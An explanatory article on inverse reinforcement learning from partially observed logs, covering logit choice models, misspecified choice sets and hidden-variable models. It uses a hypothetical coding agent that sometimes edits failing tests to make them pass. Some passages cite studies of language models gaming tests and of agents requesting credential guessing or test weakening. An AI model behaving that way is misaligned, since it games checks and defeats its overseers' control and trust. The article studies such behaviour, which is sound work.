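# Inverse reinforcement learning from partially observed agent choices

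## Inferring an objective from a complete record of choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for actions that serve the agent's purpose better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the rewards and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. In IRL, an observer starts with a record of the agent's behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it.

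Econometricians and computer scientists have worked on this problem mostly separately, the first as discrete choice, the statistical analysis of how people pick one option from several, and the second as IRL. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how the two fields arrived at nearly the same equations. Both have mostly studied people's choices. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known early case in which researchers learned an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features and used them to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of concerns travellers' routes in Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and data from 110 million trips. Work on this problem with AI agents as the choosers dates mostly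 from 2025 and 2026 and takes its basic theory from these older studies.

### What it means to attribute an objective

The observer is whoever reads the record, and the agent's objective is the reward or utility function that the observer attributes to the agent. An objective is a hypothesis about behaviour, namely that the agent chooses as if it were maximising this function, whether or not it has a goal written inside it.

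Suppose a shopper buys bundle A when B costs no more, buys B when C costs no more, and buys C when A costs strictly less. If more of every good is better, no utility function fits these purchases, because it would have to rank A at least as high as B, B at least as high as C, and C above A. Afriat's theorem, a result from economics, establishes that under the same assumption, some utility function fits a finite record of purchases exactly when the record contains no such cycle, of any length. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies the theorem to radar systems. If a utility function fits the purchases, so does any transformation of it that preserves the ranking of the bundles, so consistent choices reveal the order of the shopper's preferences but not their strength.

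### The problem in symbols

IRL usually concerns agents that act repeatedly in an environment that their actions change. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five components:

- S, the set of states the environment can be in. For a coding agent, a state might be the contents of the repository together with the latest test results.
- A, the set of actions.
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
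- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy. The value of a single action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

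Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

In the inverse problem, the observer knows everything except R. The observer is given either the policy itself or a set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and must find an R that explains this evidence.

The idea goes back to Stuart Russell, who in 1998 listed what an observer would need: measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of the sensory inputs to the agent, and a model of the physical environment (quoted in Choi and Kim, 2011, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*). *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) then formulated the problem mathematically. According to Rawat and Rust, Ng and Russell had two uses in mind: modelling how humans and animals learn, and supplying a reward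 function for building an agent that behaves well in some domain.

Ng and Russell's condition for a reward function to explain a policy is that, in every state, the action the agent takes has a Q value at least as high as that of every alternative. For a fixed policy, the value function V depends linearly on the rewards, so the condition becomes a list of linear inequalities that standard methods can solve. Too many reward functions satisfy these inequalities. Setting every reward to zero always works, because every action is then as good as every other. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and proposed heuristics for choosing among the solutions, chiefly to prefer the reward function that separates the observed policy most sharply from inferior ones. In the version that Choi and Kim restate, the algorithm also favours reward functions with few non-zero entries.

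Such rules produce a single answer, but they are conventions that the observer brings, and an agent with quite different rewards could behave in the same way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that researchers in the field have commonly responded by adding assumptions until the answer becomes unique. Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, and partially identified if unlimited data would only narrow it to a set of possible values.

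### From utilities to choice probabilities

A second weakness of Ng and Russell's condition is that it barely allows an agent's choices to vary. If an agent fixes the code on Monday and edits the test on Tuesday, in what the log records as the same state, both choices satisfy the condition only if they are exactly tied. Statistical work therefore needs a model in which better options are more likely to be chosen but worse ones remain possible. The usual model adds random noise to the utility of each option.

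Take a single decision with options 1 to n. The agent's total utility for option i is

U(i) = u(i) + ε(i),

where u(i) is the part that the observer wants to infer and ε(i) is noise. The agent picks the option with the largest total. Assume that the noise terms are independent of one another and that each follows the Gumbel distribution, also called the type I extreme value distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

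The choice probabilities follow in a few lines, as in the proof that Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives. The total for option i falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−(x − u(i)))). Suppose that the total for option k comes out at exactly x. The agent picks k if all the other totals lie below x, and since the noise terms are independent, the probability of that is the product of the separate probabilities. Multiply this product by the density of U(k) at x, and the exponents collect into a single sum:

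exp(u(k)) · exp(−x) · exp(−W · exp(−x)), where W = exp(u(1)) + … + exp(u(n)).

It remains to add up over every value x could take. Substituting t = exp(−x) turns the integral into that of exp(−W·t) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/W. Hence

P(k) = exp(u(k)) / W.

This is the logit rule, also called the Luce, softmax or Boltzmann rule in other literatures. The agent chooses each option with probability proportional to its weight, which is the exponential of the option's utility. The rule is popular largely because it is convenient. Rawat and Rust point out that other natural assumptions about the noise, such as a normal distribution, give no formula of this kind and require much more computation.

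In *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021) studied drivers in the Brazilian city of Fortaleza. They argue that drivers always take the best option, and that the apparent noise in their choices comes from reasons the observer doesn't know. A second tradition in IRL assumes that the agent itself randomises, as though it received a bonus for varying its behaviour. Kang proves that the two accounts give identical probabilities when their scales match, so they can't be distinguished from logged states and actions, however many there are. A language model that samples its output at random may well show both kinds of noise.

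### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Divide the probability of one option by that of another and W cancels:

P(i) / P(j) = exp(u(i)) / exp(u(j)).

The odds between two options do not depend on which other options are present, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). IIA follows from the Gumbel assumption, but the logit formula can also be derived from IIA. Train (2012) recounts in *Logit* that the psychologist Duncan Luce did this in 1959 without mentioning noise. Marley later showed that extreme-value (Gumbel) noise leads to the same formula, and Daniel McFadden proved in 1974 that the formula implies such noise within the random-utility framework.

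IIA is often false for options that resemble each other. The course slides *Random Utility Models 2* give the standard counterexample, which they credit to McFadden. A commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and also between driving and taking a blue bus. Offered all three, the commuter plausibly drives half the time and splits the other half between the buses. The logit rule instead gives each option a third, so adding a second bus that differs only in colour reduces the car's share from a half to a third.

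Another example in the slides, from Gérard Debreu, raises a more serious problem for the logit rule. Someone is indifferent between a trip to Rome and a trip to Paris, and still indifferent when the Paris trip comes with an extra dollar, yet always prefers Paris with the dollar to Paris without it. Under the logit rule, the two indifferences give all three options equal weight, which makes the consistent preference for the extra dollar impossible.

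### Fitting the rule to a log

Suppose that the log contains N decisions. At decision t the agent chose action a(t) from a set of options C(t). If the decisions are independent given the utilities, the probability of the whole log is the product of the separate choice probabilities:

L(u) = Π exp(u(a(t))) / Σ exp(u(b)), with the product over decisions t and the sum over every option b in C(t).

This is the likelihood when treated as a function of the unknown utilities. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007) combines the evidence of the expert's actions with prior knowledge and returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single estimate. When actions have lasting consequences, Q(s, a) replaces u(a), and separating present reward from future value becomes an additional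 problem.

The numerator of each factor contains only the action the agent took. The denominator contains every option the agent could have chosen, including options it never chose anywhere in the log.

### A coding agent with three options

A hypothetical coding agent that encounters a failing test can fix the code, edit the test so that it passes, or ask a person. This example ignores what happens after the decision and assigns weights of 4 to fixing, 2 to editing and 1 to asking. The weights sum to 7, so the agent fixes the code in 4/7 of cases (57%), edits the test in 2/7 (29%) and asks in 1/7 (14%).

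An observer who sees only the shares can recover the weights 4, 2 and 1 by dividing each share by the share for asking. Maximum likelihood gives the same result. If n(i) is the number of times the agent chose option i, the log-likelihood is Σ n(i)·u(i) − N·log W. Setting its derivative with respect to each u(i) to zero gives n(i)/N = P(i), so the best-fitting weights make the predicted shares equal the observed shares.

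With 70 decisions split 40, 20 and 10, the log is about 22,000 times more probable under weights of 4, 2 and 1 than under equal weights. The noise model therefore rules out Ng and Russell's degenerate solution of zero reward for everything, at least for a single repeated decision, because an agent with that reward would choose each option about a third of the time.

The sizes of the weights are still uncertain after 70 decisions. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio of fixing to editing runs from 1.2 to 3.4. With 7,000 decisions in the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 1.9 and 2.1. This uncertainty shrinks as the log grows because the ratio is identified.

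Other quantities stay out of reach however long the log. Add 10 to all three utilities and every weight grows by the same factor, which cancels from the shares. Taking logarithms of the odds shows exactly what the data determine:

log(P(i) / P(j)) = u(i) − u(j).

Rawat and Rust derive the corresponding result for sequences of choices, where only differences between Q values are identified. For the coding agent, the value of fixing the code is log 2, or about 0.69, higher than that of editing the test, which is higher than that of asking a person by the same amount. These data can't determine whether the agent's utility for editing tests is positive or negative, because the zero point is arbitrary. An observer can set it by convention, for instance by assigning zero utility to asking a person, but the signs of the other utilities then depend on that convention.

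The unit of utility is arbitrary too. Let the noise have scale σ, so that the weights become exp(u(i)/σ). Doubling both the utilities and σ leaves the shares in the log unchanged. Halving σ while leaving the utilities alone squares the weights to 16, 4 and 1, and the agent now fixes the code in 76% of cases and edits the test in 19%. An observer who assumed σ was still 1 would conclude that the agent had come to care twice as much about the difference, when it had only become more consistent. The same problem arises in comparing two agents. A larger inferred gap between fixing and editing may reflect stronger preferences or less noise, and an observer cannot tell which from the shares alone.

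Within these limits, an observer can use the complete log to infer the ranking of the options and the ratios between their weights. If the logit rule holds, the observer can also predict choices in a situation they have never seen. For example, if the agent could not ask a person, it should fix the code in two thirds of cases and edit the test in one third. This forecast relies on IIA, so it depends on how the observer divides up the options. As in the example of the two buses, splitting one option into two changes the predicted shares. If the observer counts "delete the failing check" and "skip the test" as separate options and gives each a weight of 2, the predicted share of fixing when the agent can still ask a person drops from 4/7 to 4/9.

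### Three gaps in a log

All of this assumes a complete record. Arora and Doshi's formal definition of IRL requires the demonstrated trajectories to be "perfectly observed". A log can fail to meet this requirement in three ways.

**The choice set is unrecorded.** An entry in the coding agent's log reads "test failed; agent edited test", but the log doesn't show whether the agent could have contacted a person in that session. The feasible set consists of the actions the agent could have carried out. The considered set, which economists call the consideration set, consists of the feasible actions the agent evaluated before choosing. An agent may have a messaging tool but never consider using it. The choice set is the set the agent actually chose from, which is the considered set, and it equals the feasible set only if the agent considered every feasible action. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the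 logit model* lists a choice set for each individual as the model's first ingredient. The likelihood can't be calculated without one, because its denominator is a sum over the options in the choice set. An observer whose log omits the choice set has to assume one, and a wrong assumption can distort the inferred weights.

**Some choices are missing from the record or recorded ambiguously.** If the logging service crashes for an hour, the agent's choices during that hour are lost. If the log records only that "files changed", fixing the code and editing the test look the same. Roboticists call the first case occlusion. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) divides each trajectory into a visible part and a hidden part and looks for the reward function that best explains the behaviour. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues had a similar problem with road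 traffic, because their 272 fixed sensors could be anywhere from a few metres to several kilometres apart and did not record the turns cars made in between. These methods were developed for vehicles and robots, and their performance there is not evidence of how well they would work on logs of AI agents.

**The log omits information that the agent had.** Before editing the test, the coding agent read a note from the project's maintainer saying that the test was out of date. The log records the edit but not the note. Suppose that such notes appear in two sevenths of sessions, and that the agent edits the test in exactly those sessions. In the remaining sessions, it fixes the code four times as often as it asks a person. The overall shares are again 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the observer again infers a weight of 2 for editing tests. The observer therefore concludes that the agent is moderately willing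 to tamper with tests, when in fact it edits a test only if someone has told it that the test is wrong.

The noise term already covers a mild form of this last gap. In Rawat and Rust's account, ε represents factors that the agent observes and others do not, and the logit rule can account for them if they are independent across options and follow the assumed distribution. The maintainer's note breaks those conditions because it changes the agent's behaviour completely whenever it appears. Russell's 1998 list of required data included the agent's sensory inputs as well as its behaviour, and a log without the note is missing one of those inputs.

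### Partly sighted agents and partly informed observers

An older line of research has a similar name but addresses a different problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2009) ext​ends Ng and Russell's algorithm to agents that cannot see the true state of their environment. Such an agent receives only observations that give evidence about the state, and it acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. The coding agent is in this position if it sees a failing test and cannot tell whether the code or the test is wrong. It might assign a probability of 0.7 to the code being wrong and act on that belief.

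In that problem, the agent has a limited view of the environment, but the observer is well informed. In their fuller treatment of 2011, Choi and Kim give the observer a model of the environment and either the agent's whole policy or trajectories of its actions and observations. The observer can then update beliefs by the same rule as the agent, and so knows what the agent thought likely at each step. The belief takes the place of the state, and Ng and Russell's reasoning applies to it. The problem is hard because finding the best policy over beliefs takes far more computation than finding one over known states.

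When the log has gaps, the observer is missing part of what the agent saw, did or could have done, though the agent may have seen everything it needed. Faster computation does not restore the missing entries. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) covers the agent's incomplete view and the observer's in separate subsections. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) credits Bogert and Doshi with the first thorough work on an observer whose view is obstructed. That work came some years after Choi and Kim dealt with an agent whose view is incomplete.

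Both difficulties can affect the same log. If the coding agent was unsure whether the test was wrong, and the log doesn't include the files it consulted, the observer has to first guess what evidence the agent had and then infer what it believed. The agent might have edited the test because it mistakenly believed the test was faulty, or because it was willing to make a correct test pass by any means, and the log entry would be the same.

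## What goes wrong when the observer assumes the wrong options

When a log omits the choice set, the observer has to assume which options the agent chose from. The observer can misjudge what the agent was able to do or what it considered, and can't detect either mistake from a log that lists only actions.

### Four sets of options

Economists usually infer that someone prefers x to y if they choose x while y is available. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, point out that this assumes the person considered y. Someone using a search engine may look only at the first page of results and choose the best one there, even though they would have preferred a result on the second page. An observer who knows nothing about which options the person considered can't rule out that they ignored everything except the one they chose, in which case the choice reveals no preference.

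Suppose the coding agent edits the test without asking a person. If it has a messaging tool but never thinks of using it, asking is in the feasible set but not in the considered set or the choice set, so the agent's failure to ask is no evidence of how much it values asking. If the agent considers asking and rejects it, asking is in the choice set, and the rejection is evidence that the agent values asking less than editing the test. One rejection is weak evidence, because an agent that follows the logit rule often passes over even its favourite option. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, it passes over its favourite, fixing the code, in three sessions out of seven.

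Some agents neglect an option on purpose. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a person who is short of time and decides what to look at by weighing each option's likely value against the effort of inspecting it. A coding agent might likewise skip the messaging tool because people usually take hours to reply. It then leaves asking out of the considered set because of an earlier judgement about its value. The agent's preferences helped determine which options it considered, which makes those preferences harder to infer than if options dropped out at random.

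A refused tool call is harder to classify, because the agent tried something that seems to lie outside the feasible set. Suppose the agent tries to message a person, the permission system refuses, and the agent then edits the test. The observer can account for this by treating attempts, rather than their results, as the options. Calling the messaging tool was then a feasible option that the agent chose, and editing the test was a separate decision it made after losing the option of asking.

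*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents that run into deliberate access restrictions, separates requests from results in this way. Some agents requested operations to guess credentials, open protected files or weaken tests. The study counts these requests as failures of behaviour without implying that the operations succeeded.

People also attempt things that turn out to be impossible. In a 2017 essay on inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong model of the agent, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed would conclude that they wanted a walk and not a drink.

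### Mistaking unavailability for dislike

Suppose now that nobody is on call in half of the coding agent's sessions, and that the agent knows when this is so. The shares in the log are then the average of the agent's shares with and without the option of asking:

- fix the code: ½ · 4/7 + ½ · 2/3 = 26/42
- edit the test: ½ · 2/7 + ½ · 1/3 = 13/42
- ask a person: ½ · 1/7 + ½ · 0 = 3/42

An observer who assumes that asking was always available fits weights for fixing, editing and asking in the ratio 26 to 13 to 3. The inferred odds of fixing over asking are 26/3, or about 8.67 to 1, when the true odds are 4 to 1. The observer overestimates these odds because it counts times when the agent couldn't ask as evidence that the agent dislikes asking. The odds of fixing over editing are still correct at 2 to 1 by IIA, because both options were always available.

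The error grows the more often the option is missing. If asking is available in a fraction q of sessions, the inferred odds of fixing over asking are 4 + (14/3)(1 − q)/q. These odds are 4.5 to 1 if asking is available in 90% of sessions and 46 to 1 if it is available in 10%.

A longer log makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer. With 42 sessions in these proportions, an approximate 95% interval for the odds of fixing over asking runs from 2.6 to 29, which includes the true value of 4. With 4,200 sessions, the interval runs from 7.7 to 9.8 and excludes the true value. Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, warns that a wrong assumption about the considered set can make estimates in models of human choice inconsistent, meaning that they fail to approach the true value as the data grow.

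Comparing the fitted model with the log doesn't expose the mistake either, because the wrong weights reproduce the overall shares exactly. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an algorithm trained only to predict the recorded actions can easily infer the wrong values. In their similar example, an observer who wrongly thinks an agent can take an action may infer that the agent strongly values not taking it. The error shows up when circumstances change. If the organisation puts someone on call at all times, the observer expects the coding agent to ask in 7% of sessions, but it asks in 14%.

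The observer ranks the options correctly in this example, but it can also get the order wrong. Suppose asking has a weight of 8 instead of 1, making it the agent's most preferred option, and is still unavailable half the time. The shares are then 20/42 for fixing, 10/42 for editing and 12/42 for asking. The observer concludes that the agent prefers fixing to asking by 5 to 3, when the agent actually prefers asking to fixing by 2 to 1.

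The same error can occur in evaluations of AI agents when permissions change. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how readily language models exploit test cases, comparing agents that can edit the tests with agents that can only read them. Read-only access was particularly effective at reducing cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by modifying tests, but it did not stop other tricks, such as writing code that handles the tested inputs as special cases. An observer who compared logs from the two settings without knowing about the permissions would think that the model's preference for editing tests had disappeared. In read-only sessions, the coding agent would fix the code 4/5 of the time and ask 1/5 of the time. If the observer assumed that it could still edit the tests, the maximum likelihood estimate of the weight of editing would be zero.

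Recording refused calls can sometimes prevent the error. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether anyone is on call and finds out only by trying to ask. When nobody is, it still tries to ask in 1/7 of sessions, then fixes or edits in the ratio 2 to 1. Its completed actions in those sessions are 2/3 fixes and 1/3 edits, the same as if it had known from the start, so a log of completed actions is as misleading as before. A log of first attempts has 4/7 fixes, 2/7 edits and 1/7 requests whether or not anyone is on call, so it gives the right weights. This works only if the agent doesn't learn to expect refusals and trying carries no penalty.

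In a Markov decision process, an observer can mistake the agent's options by assuming the wrong transition function T. A blocked action leaves the state unchanged, so an observer who thinks the action works has the wrong T. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that a very wide range of behavioural models are not robust to even arbitrarily small errors in T. This result concerns what can happen in principle, and doesn't imply that every small error does serious damage. By contrast, the paper finds that the logit model is robust to any error in the assumed noise level.

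### Five kinds of wrong choice set

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this problem for robots (the observers) that learn what a person (the agent) wants. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A cheaper pack with more peanuts sits nearby in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

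Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by how the assumed set compares with the person's actual choice set. It may be too small, too large, or overlapping, with each set containing options the other lacks. They also classify the errors by whether the person could choose the best option across both sets, judged by the person's true reward function. Class names begin with A if the person could and with B if only the robot's assumed set contained that option.

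| Class | Assumed set | Best option | Robot's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | In both sets | Usually too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too large | In both sets | Usually too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Overlapping | In both sets | Usually too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too large | Only in assumed set | Usually too low | 0.228 |
| B3 | Overlapping | Only in assumed set | No clear pattern | 2.059 |

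There is no class B1, because a set that is too small can't contain an option that the person lacked. If the best option were available to the person but missing from the assumed set, the person would choose it, and the robot would observe a choice outside that set. It could then detect the error and fall back on some safe behaviour.

Freedman and colleagues ran their experiments in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares. A route starts in the upper left corner and ends at a goal in the lower right or after 35 steps. Some squares contain lava in varying amounts, and each time step carries a penalty. The robot is given the reward for reaching the goal but has to learn the weights for lava and time. A simulated person demonstrates the best route in their choice set, and the robot updates its beliefs by the logit rule, once with the correct choice set and once with the wrong one. They generated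 six random pairs of sets for each class in each grid, for a total of 24 runs per class.

Two measures describe the effect of assuming the wrong set of options. Entropy change compares how spread out the robot's beliefs are after learning with the correct set and with the wrong one. It is positive if the wrong set makes the robot overconfident and negative if it makes the robot underconfident. Regret is the true reward the robot earns after learning with the correct set, minus what it earns after learning with the wrong one. It can be negative, because a wrong assumption may happen to push the robot towards the truth. The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong set often made no difference to how well the robot performed.

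The results for A1 and A2 are equal in size and opposite in sign, with mean entropy changes of 0.256 and −0.256. Suppose R(C, c) is the true reward the robot earns after seeing choice c and assuming set C. If the person's actual set is X and the robot assumes Y, regret is R(X, c) − R(Y, c). Swapping the sets gives R(Y, c) − R(X, c), so the two regrets sum to zero. This requires the person to make the same choice from either set, which holds in A1 and A2 because both sets contain the best option. If each pair (X, Y) is also as likely as (Y, X), the expected regret is exactly zero.

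The second condition rarely holds for someone reading an agent's log, so such an observer can seldom rely on the theorem. An observer who assumes the agent chose from all its installed tools will tend to include options the agent never considered, without also tending to leave out options it did consider.

The coding agent with weights of 4, 2 and 1 belongs to class A2 whenever nobody is on call, since fixing the code is its best option and is always available. The observer imagines that the agent rejected asking in those sessions. The agent would usually have rejected it anyway, so the observer is right about which option the agent prefers. That may be enough for Freedman and colleagues' robot, which learns from one noiseless demonstration. Over thousands of noisy choices, however, the imagined rejections lead the observer to overestimate how strongly the agent prefers fixing the code to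 asking. The agent that would rather ask belongs to class B2, and its imagined rejections are evidence against its true preference.

B3 is the most dangerous class because the person's choice can be the worst option in the assumed set. This can't happen in B2, where the assumed set includes all the person's other real options, none of them better than the choice. The choice can't mislead the robot this way in A3 either, because it is the best option in both sets. The highest regret was 24.7 in B3, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3. The run with regret 24.7 accounts for about half of the B3 mean, so the mean is less informative than the possibility of an extreme failure.

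In one B3 example, the person has only two routes, both poor, and chooses the one that crosses slightly less lava. Every other route in the robot's assumed set is shorter and crosses less lava, so the robot infers that the person wants long routes through lava. The coding agent that prefers to ask, with weights of 4 for fixing, 2 for editing and 8 for asking, could end up in a similar position. If it had no write access to the source code and nobody to ask, it could only edit the failing test or delete the entire test suite, and it would edit the test because that does less damage. An observer who assumes the options were fixing, editing and asking would see it pick the worst of the three.

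Freedman and colleagues also tested a bias that a real person might have. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considers only routes that end at the goal, because people tend to hear "goal" as the place to finish. The robot also considers a route that avoids the lava and ends elsewhere. The person would prefer that route, but it doesn't occur to them, so they demonstrate a long one that touches lava. The regret was 0.666 and the entropy change −0.614, so the robot performed badly and became less certain than it should have been. Its only mistake was assuming that the person had considered and rejected routes that end elsewhere.

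### Guessing too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues tentatively recommend that robots err towards assuming a large set of options, since this makes the mild errors of A2 more likely and the severe errors of B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) recommend the opposite in *I Know What You Meant*. They study people who control robot arms with a joystick and often can't demonstrate what they want. In one hypothetical example, a user wants the arm to carry coffee upright but can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. If the robot assumes the user could have kept the cup level, it will infer that they wanted to spill the coffee.

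The argument assumes that the person always makes the best choice available. That choice is then at least as good as every option in the actual choice set, and so at least as good as every option in any subset that contains it. A robot that assumes such a subset therefore never rules out the true reward function. In the worst case, the subset contains only the observed choice, which is consistent with every reward function, so the robot learns nothing. If the assumed set is too large, it may contain an option better than the person's choice. The robot then rules out the true reward function and, in the worst case, becomes certain of a wrong one.

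An observer can't rely on demonstrations to reveal a person's full choice set, because people seldom demonstrate what they don't want. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that a fairly consistent person with two kinds of route available has at most a 29% chance of showing the worse one in 50 demonstrations. Similarly, even if the coding agent can always ask a person, it has a 21% chance of never doing so in ten sessions, so an observer can't conclude from a short log without requests that asking was unavailable.

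Jonnavittula and Losey's robot builds a small set of options from the user's demonstrations and alternatives that would have been about as easy or easier to produce. To find these alternatives, it perturbs the demonstrated route at random and searches for two kinds of similar route, one that needs fewer joystick commands and one in which the commands change less. Ten students tested the method on three tasks: dropping rubbish behind an obstacle, stacking a marker while the arm moved erratically, and carrying coffee with a control that tilted the cup. Each gave three to five demonstrations per task. The method estimated their objectives more accurately than both Bayesian IRL that treated every route as an option and a version of the method that used only random perturbations. The students also rated it higher.

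The study is small, and its tasks prevented users from doing what they wanted, which favours a small assumed set. In Freedman and colleagues' terms, it tests class B2, where a large set also did harm in their experiments. The rules for generating alternatives also need tuning, and that tuning may have to change with the environment. An observer of a coding agent would need different rules, since tool calls have no direct equivalent of steadier joystick movements.

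The two papers also reach different conclusions about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that assuming too many options makes the robot overconfident, and they found the same in simulations with noisy choices, whereas Freedman and colleagues found that it usually makes the robot underconfident. The proof relies on perfectly rational choice, where extra options can only rule out more reward functions. This isn't guaranteed when choices are noisy. For example, say the coding agent can't ask anyone, and the observer considers two hypotheses equally likely. The agent's weights for fixing, editing and asking are either 4, 1 and 3 or 4, 3 and 1. The agent fixes the code. If the observer knows that asking was unavailable, this raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 58%. If the observer thinks that asking was possible, both hypotheses give fixing a probability of one half,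 so the observer learns nothing. With noisy choice, the direction of the error depends on the options and hypotheses.

When the agent's choices are noisy, assuming a small set of options is not safe either. A cautious observer might assume that asking was possible only in sessions where the agent asked. The agent then appears to have asked every time it could, so the likelihood keeps rising however large the weight of asking gets, even though the true weight is 1. The observer can avoid this mistake by leaving asking out of the analysis, but then can't learn how the agent values it.

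Both proposals avoid class B3 if the observer carries them out perfectly, because B3 requires an assumed set that both includes extra options and omits real ones. The choice between assuming too many options and too few then depends mainly on whether the agent's preferred option might have been unavailable. If it might, assuming too many can reverse the inferred ranking, as it did for the coding agent that would rather ask. Neither paper tested language-model agents, so how often this happens in such agents' logs is unknown.

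### When the agent overlooks part of the situation

An agent can consider every available action and still misjudge their outcomes because it has overlooked some fact. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who plans with a simplified picture of the road that leaves out some objects. The driver is more likely to include objects that matter for the plan, but including each one takes mental effort, and the driver may also habitually notice or ignore certain kinds. The driver then plans perfectly for the simplified road and drives on the real one. Attention-aware inverse planning infers these habits from the driver's behaviour.

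To compare this with standard IRL, Banerjee and colleagues used a small grid called DrivingWorld. The driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for hitting a parked car and 10 for hitting a traffic cone. Ice has no penalty of its own, but the car slips sideways on it with probability 0.4. The researchers simulated 100 trips by a driver biased towards ignoring ice. They gave the IRL method the true rewards and let it fit extra rewards for driving on ice, along with the driver's noise level and discount factor.

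Even with this freedom, IRL fitted the trips poorly. The driver crossed two ice patches between the cones about equally often, while the fitted model crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. Its driving was also much noisier, and it sometimes failed to reach the goal. The extra rewards couldn't reproduce the effect of not noticing the ice. Banerjee and colleagues chose this scenario to show that such failures exist, so it doesn't show how common they are.

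Their own method recovered the simulated drivers' habits well for ice and cones, but less well for parked cars. It also worked for 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real driving recordings, although that experiment didn't include a comparison with IRL. The method inferred the habits of only simulated drivers, each of which kept the same simplified picture for a whole trip. To infer what a driver sees, the method also needs to know the driver's rewards, which standard IRL infers by assuming that the driver sees everything.

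An observer who knows neither may be unable to separate them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analyses people who compare two outputs of an AI system, as they do when companies train language models on human feedback. In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing one output over the other are

η + β · Δ,

where Δ is the difference in value that the person would find on careful reflection, β is how much of that difference their attention picks up, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for the output shown first. A nearly even split may mean that the outputs are almost equally good, or that one is much better in a way that few people notice. Halving β and doubling Δ leaves the odds unchanged, and Xing proves that choices alone can't in general separate value, attention and default tendencies.

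Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most people choose correctly in every comparison. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but only the difference between B and C is easy to see. Then B beats C by a wide margin, A beats both by narrow margins, and a standard logit fit can give B the highest score. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models, contain cyclic patterns that no single set of scores can represent. Uneven attention would produce such cycles, but so could voters with different tastes. In a separate experiment on visual comparisons, Xing found that response times contained information, absent from the choices, about the size of the difference.

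## Treating the choice set as a hidden variable

An observer who doesn't know the agent's options can give every possible choice set a probability and estimate those probabilities along with the agent's utilities, instead of assuming one set. Econometricians developed this approach for human choosers. The economist Charles Manski set out an early version in 1977, and others have since worked out what data it needs and how to do the computation.

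### Manski's two-stage model

The agent first gets a choice set C with probability m(C), and then picks an option from C by the logit rule. The observer sees only the pick, so the probability of option a adds up all the ways it could have come about:

P(a) = Σ m(C) · P(a | C), summed over every non-empty set C of options.

P(a | C) is the logit probability of choosing a from C, and it is zero if C doesn't contain a. Preferences affect only P(a | C), while m(C) covers everything that determines which options the agent chose from. If C doesn't include asking, the model doesn't distinguish an agent that had nobody to ask from one that never thought of asking.

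In the earlier example, someone is on call in half of the coding agent's sessions, so the choice set is either {fix, edit} or {fix, edit, ask}, each with probability ½.

An observer who can't narrow down the sets in this way has many to consider. Three options form seven non-empty sets. A fourth option roughly doubles the number, to 15, because the new option can be added to each existing set or left out, and can also form a set by itself. Ten options form 1,023 sets, and a hundred form more than 10³⁰.

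### What one table of shares leaves open

Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) prove in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* that a two-stage model with no restrictions on the sets can reproduce any choice probabilities. One way is to assume that the agent had only one option each time. If the coding agent's only option was to fix the code in 26 of the 42 sessions, to edit the test in 13 and to ask in 3, it would produce the same log whatever its preferences were.

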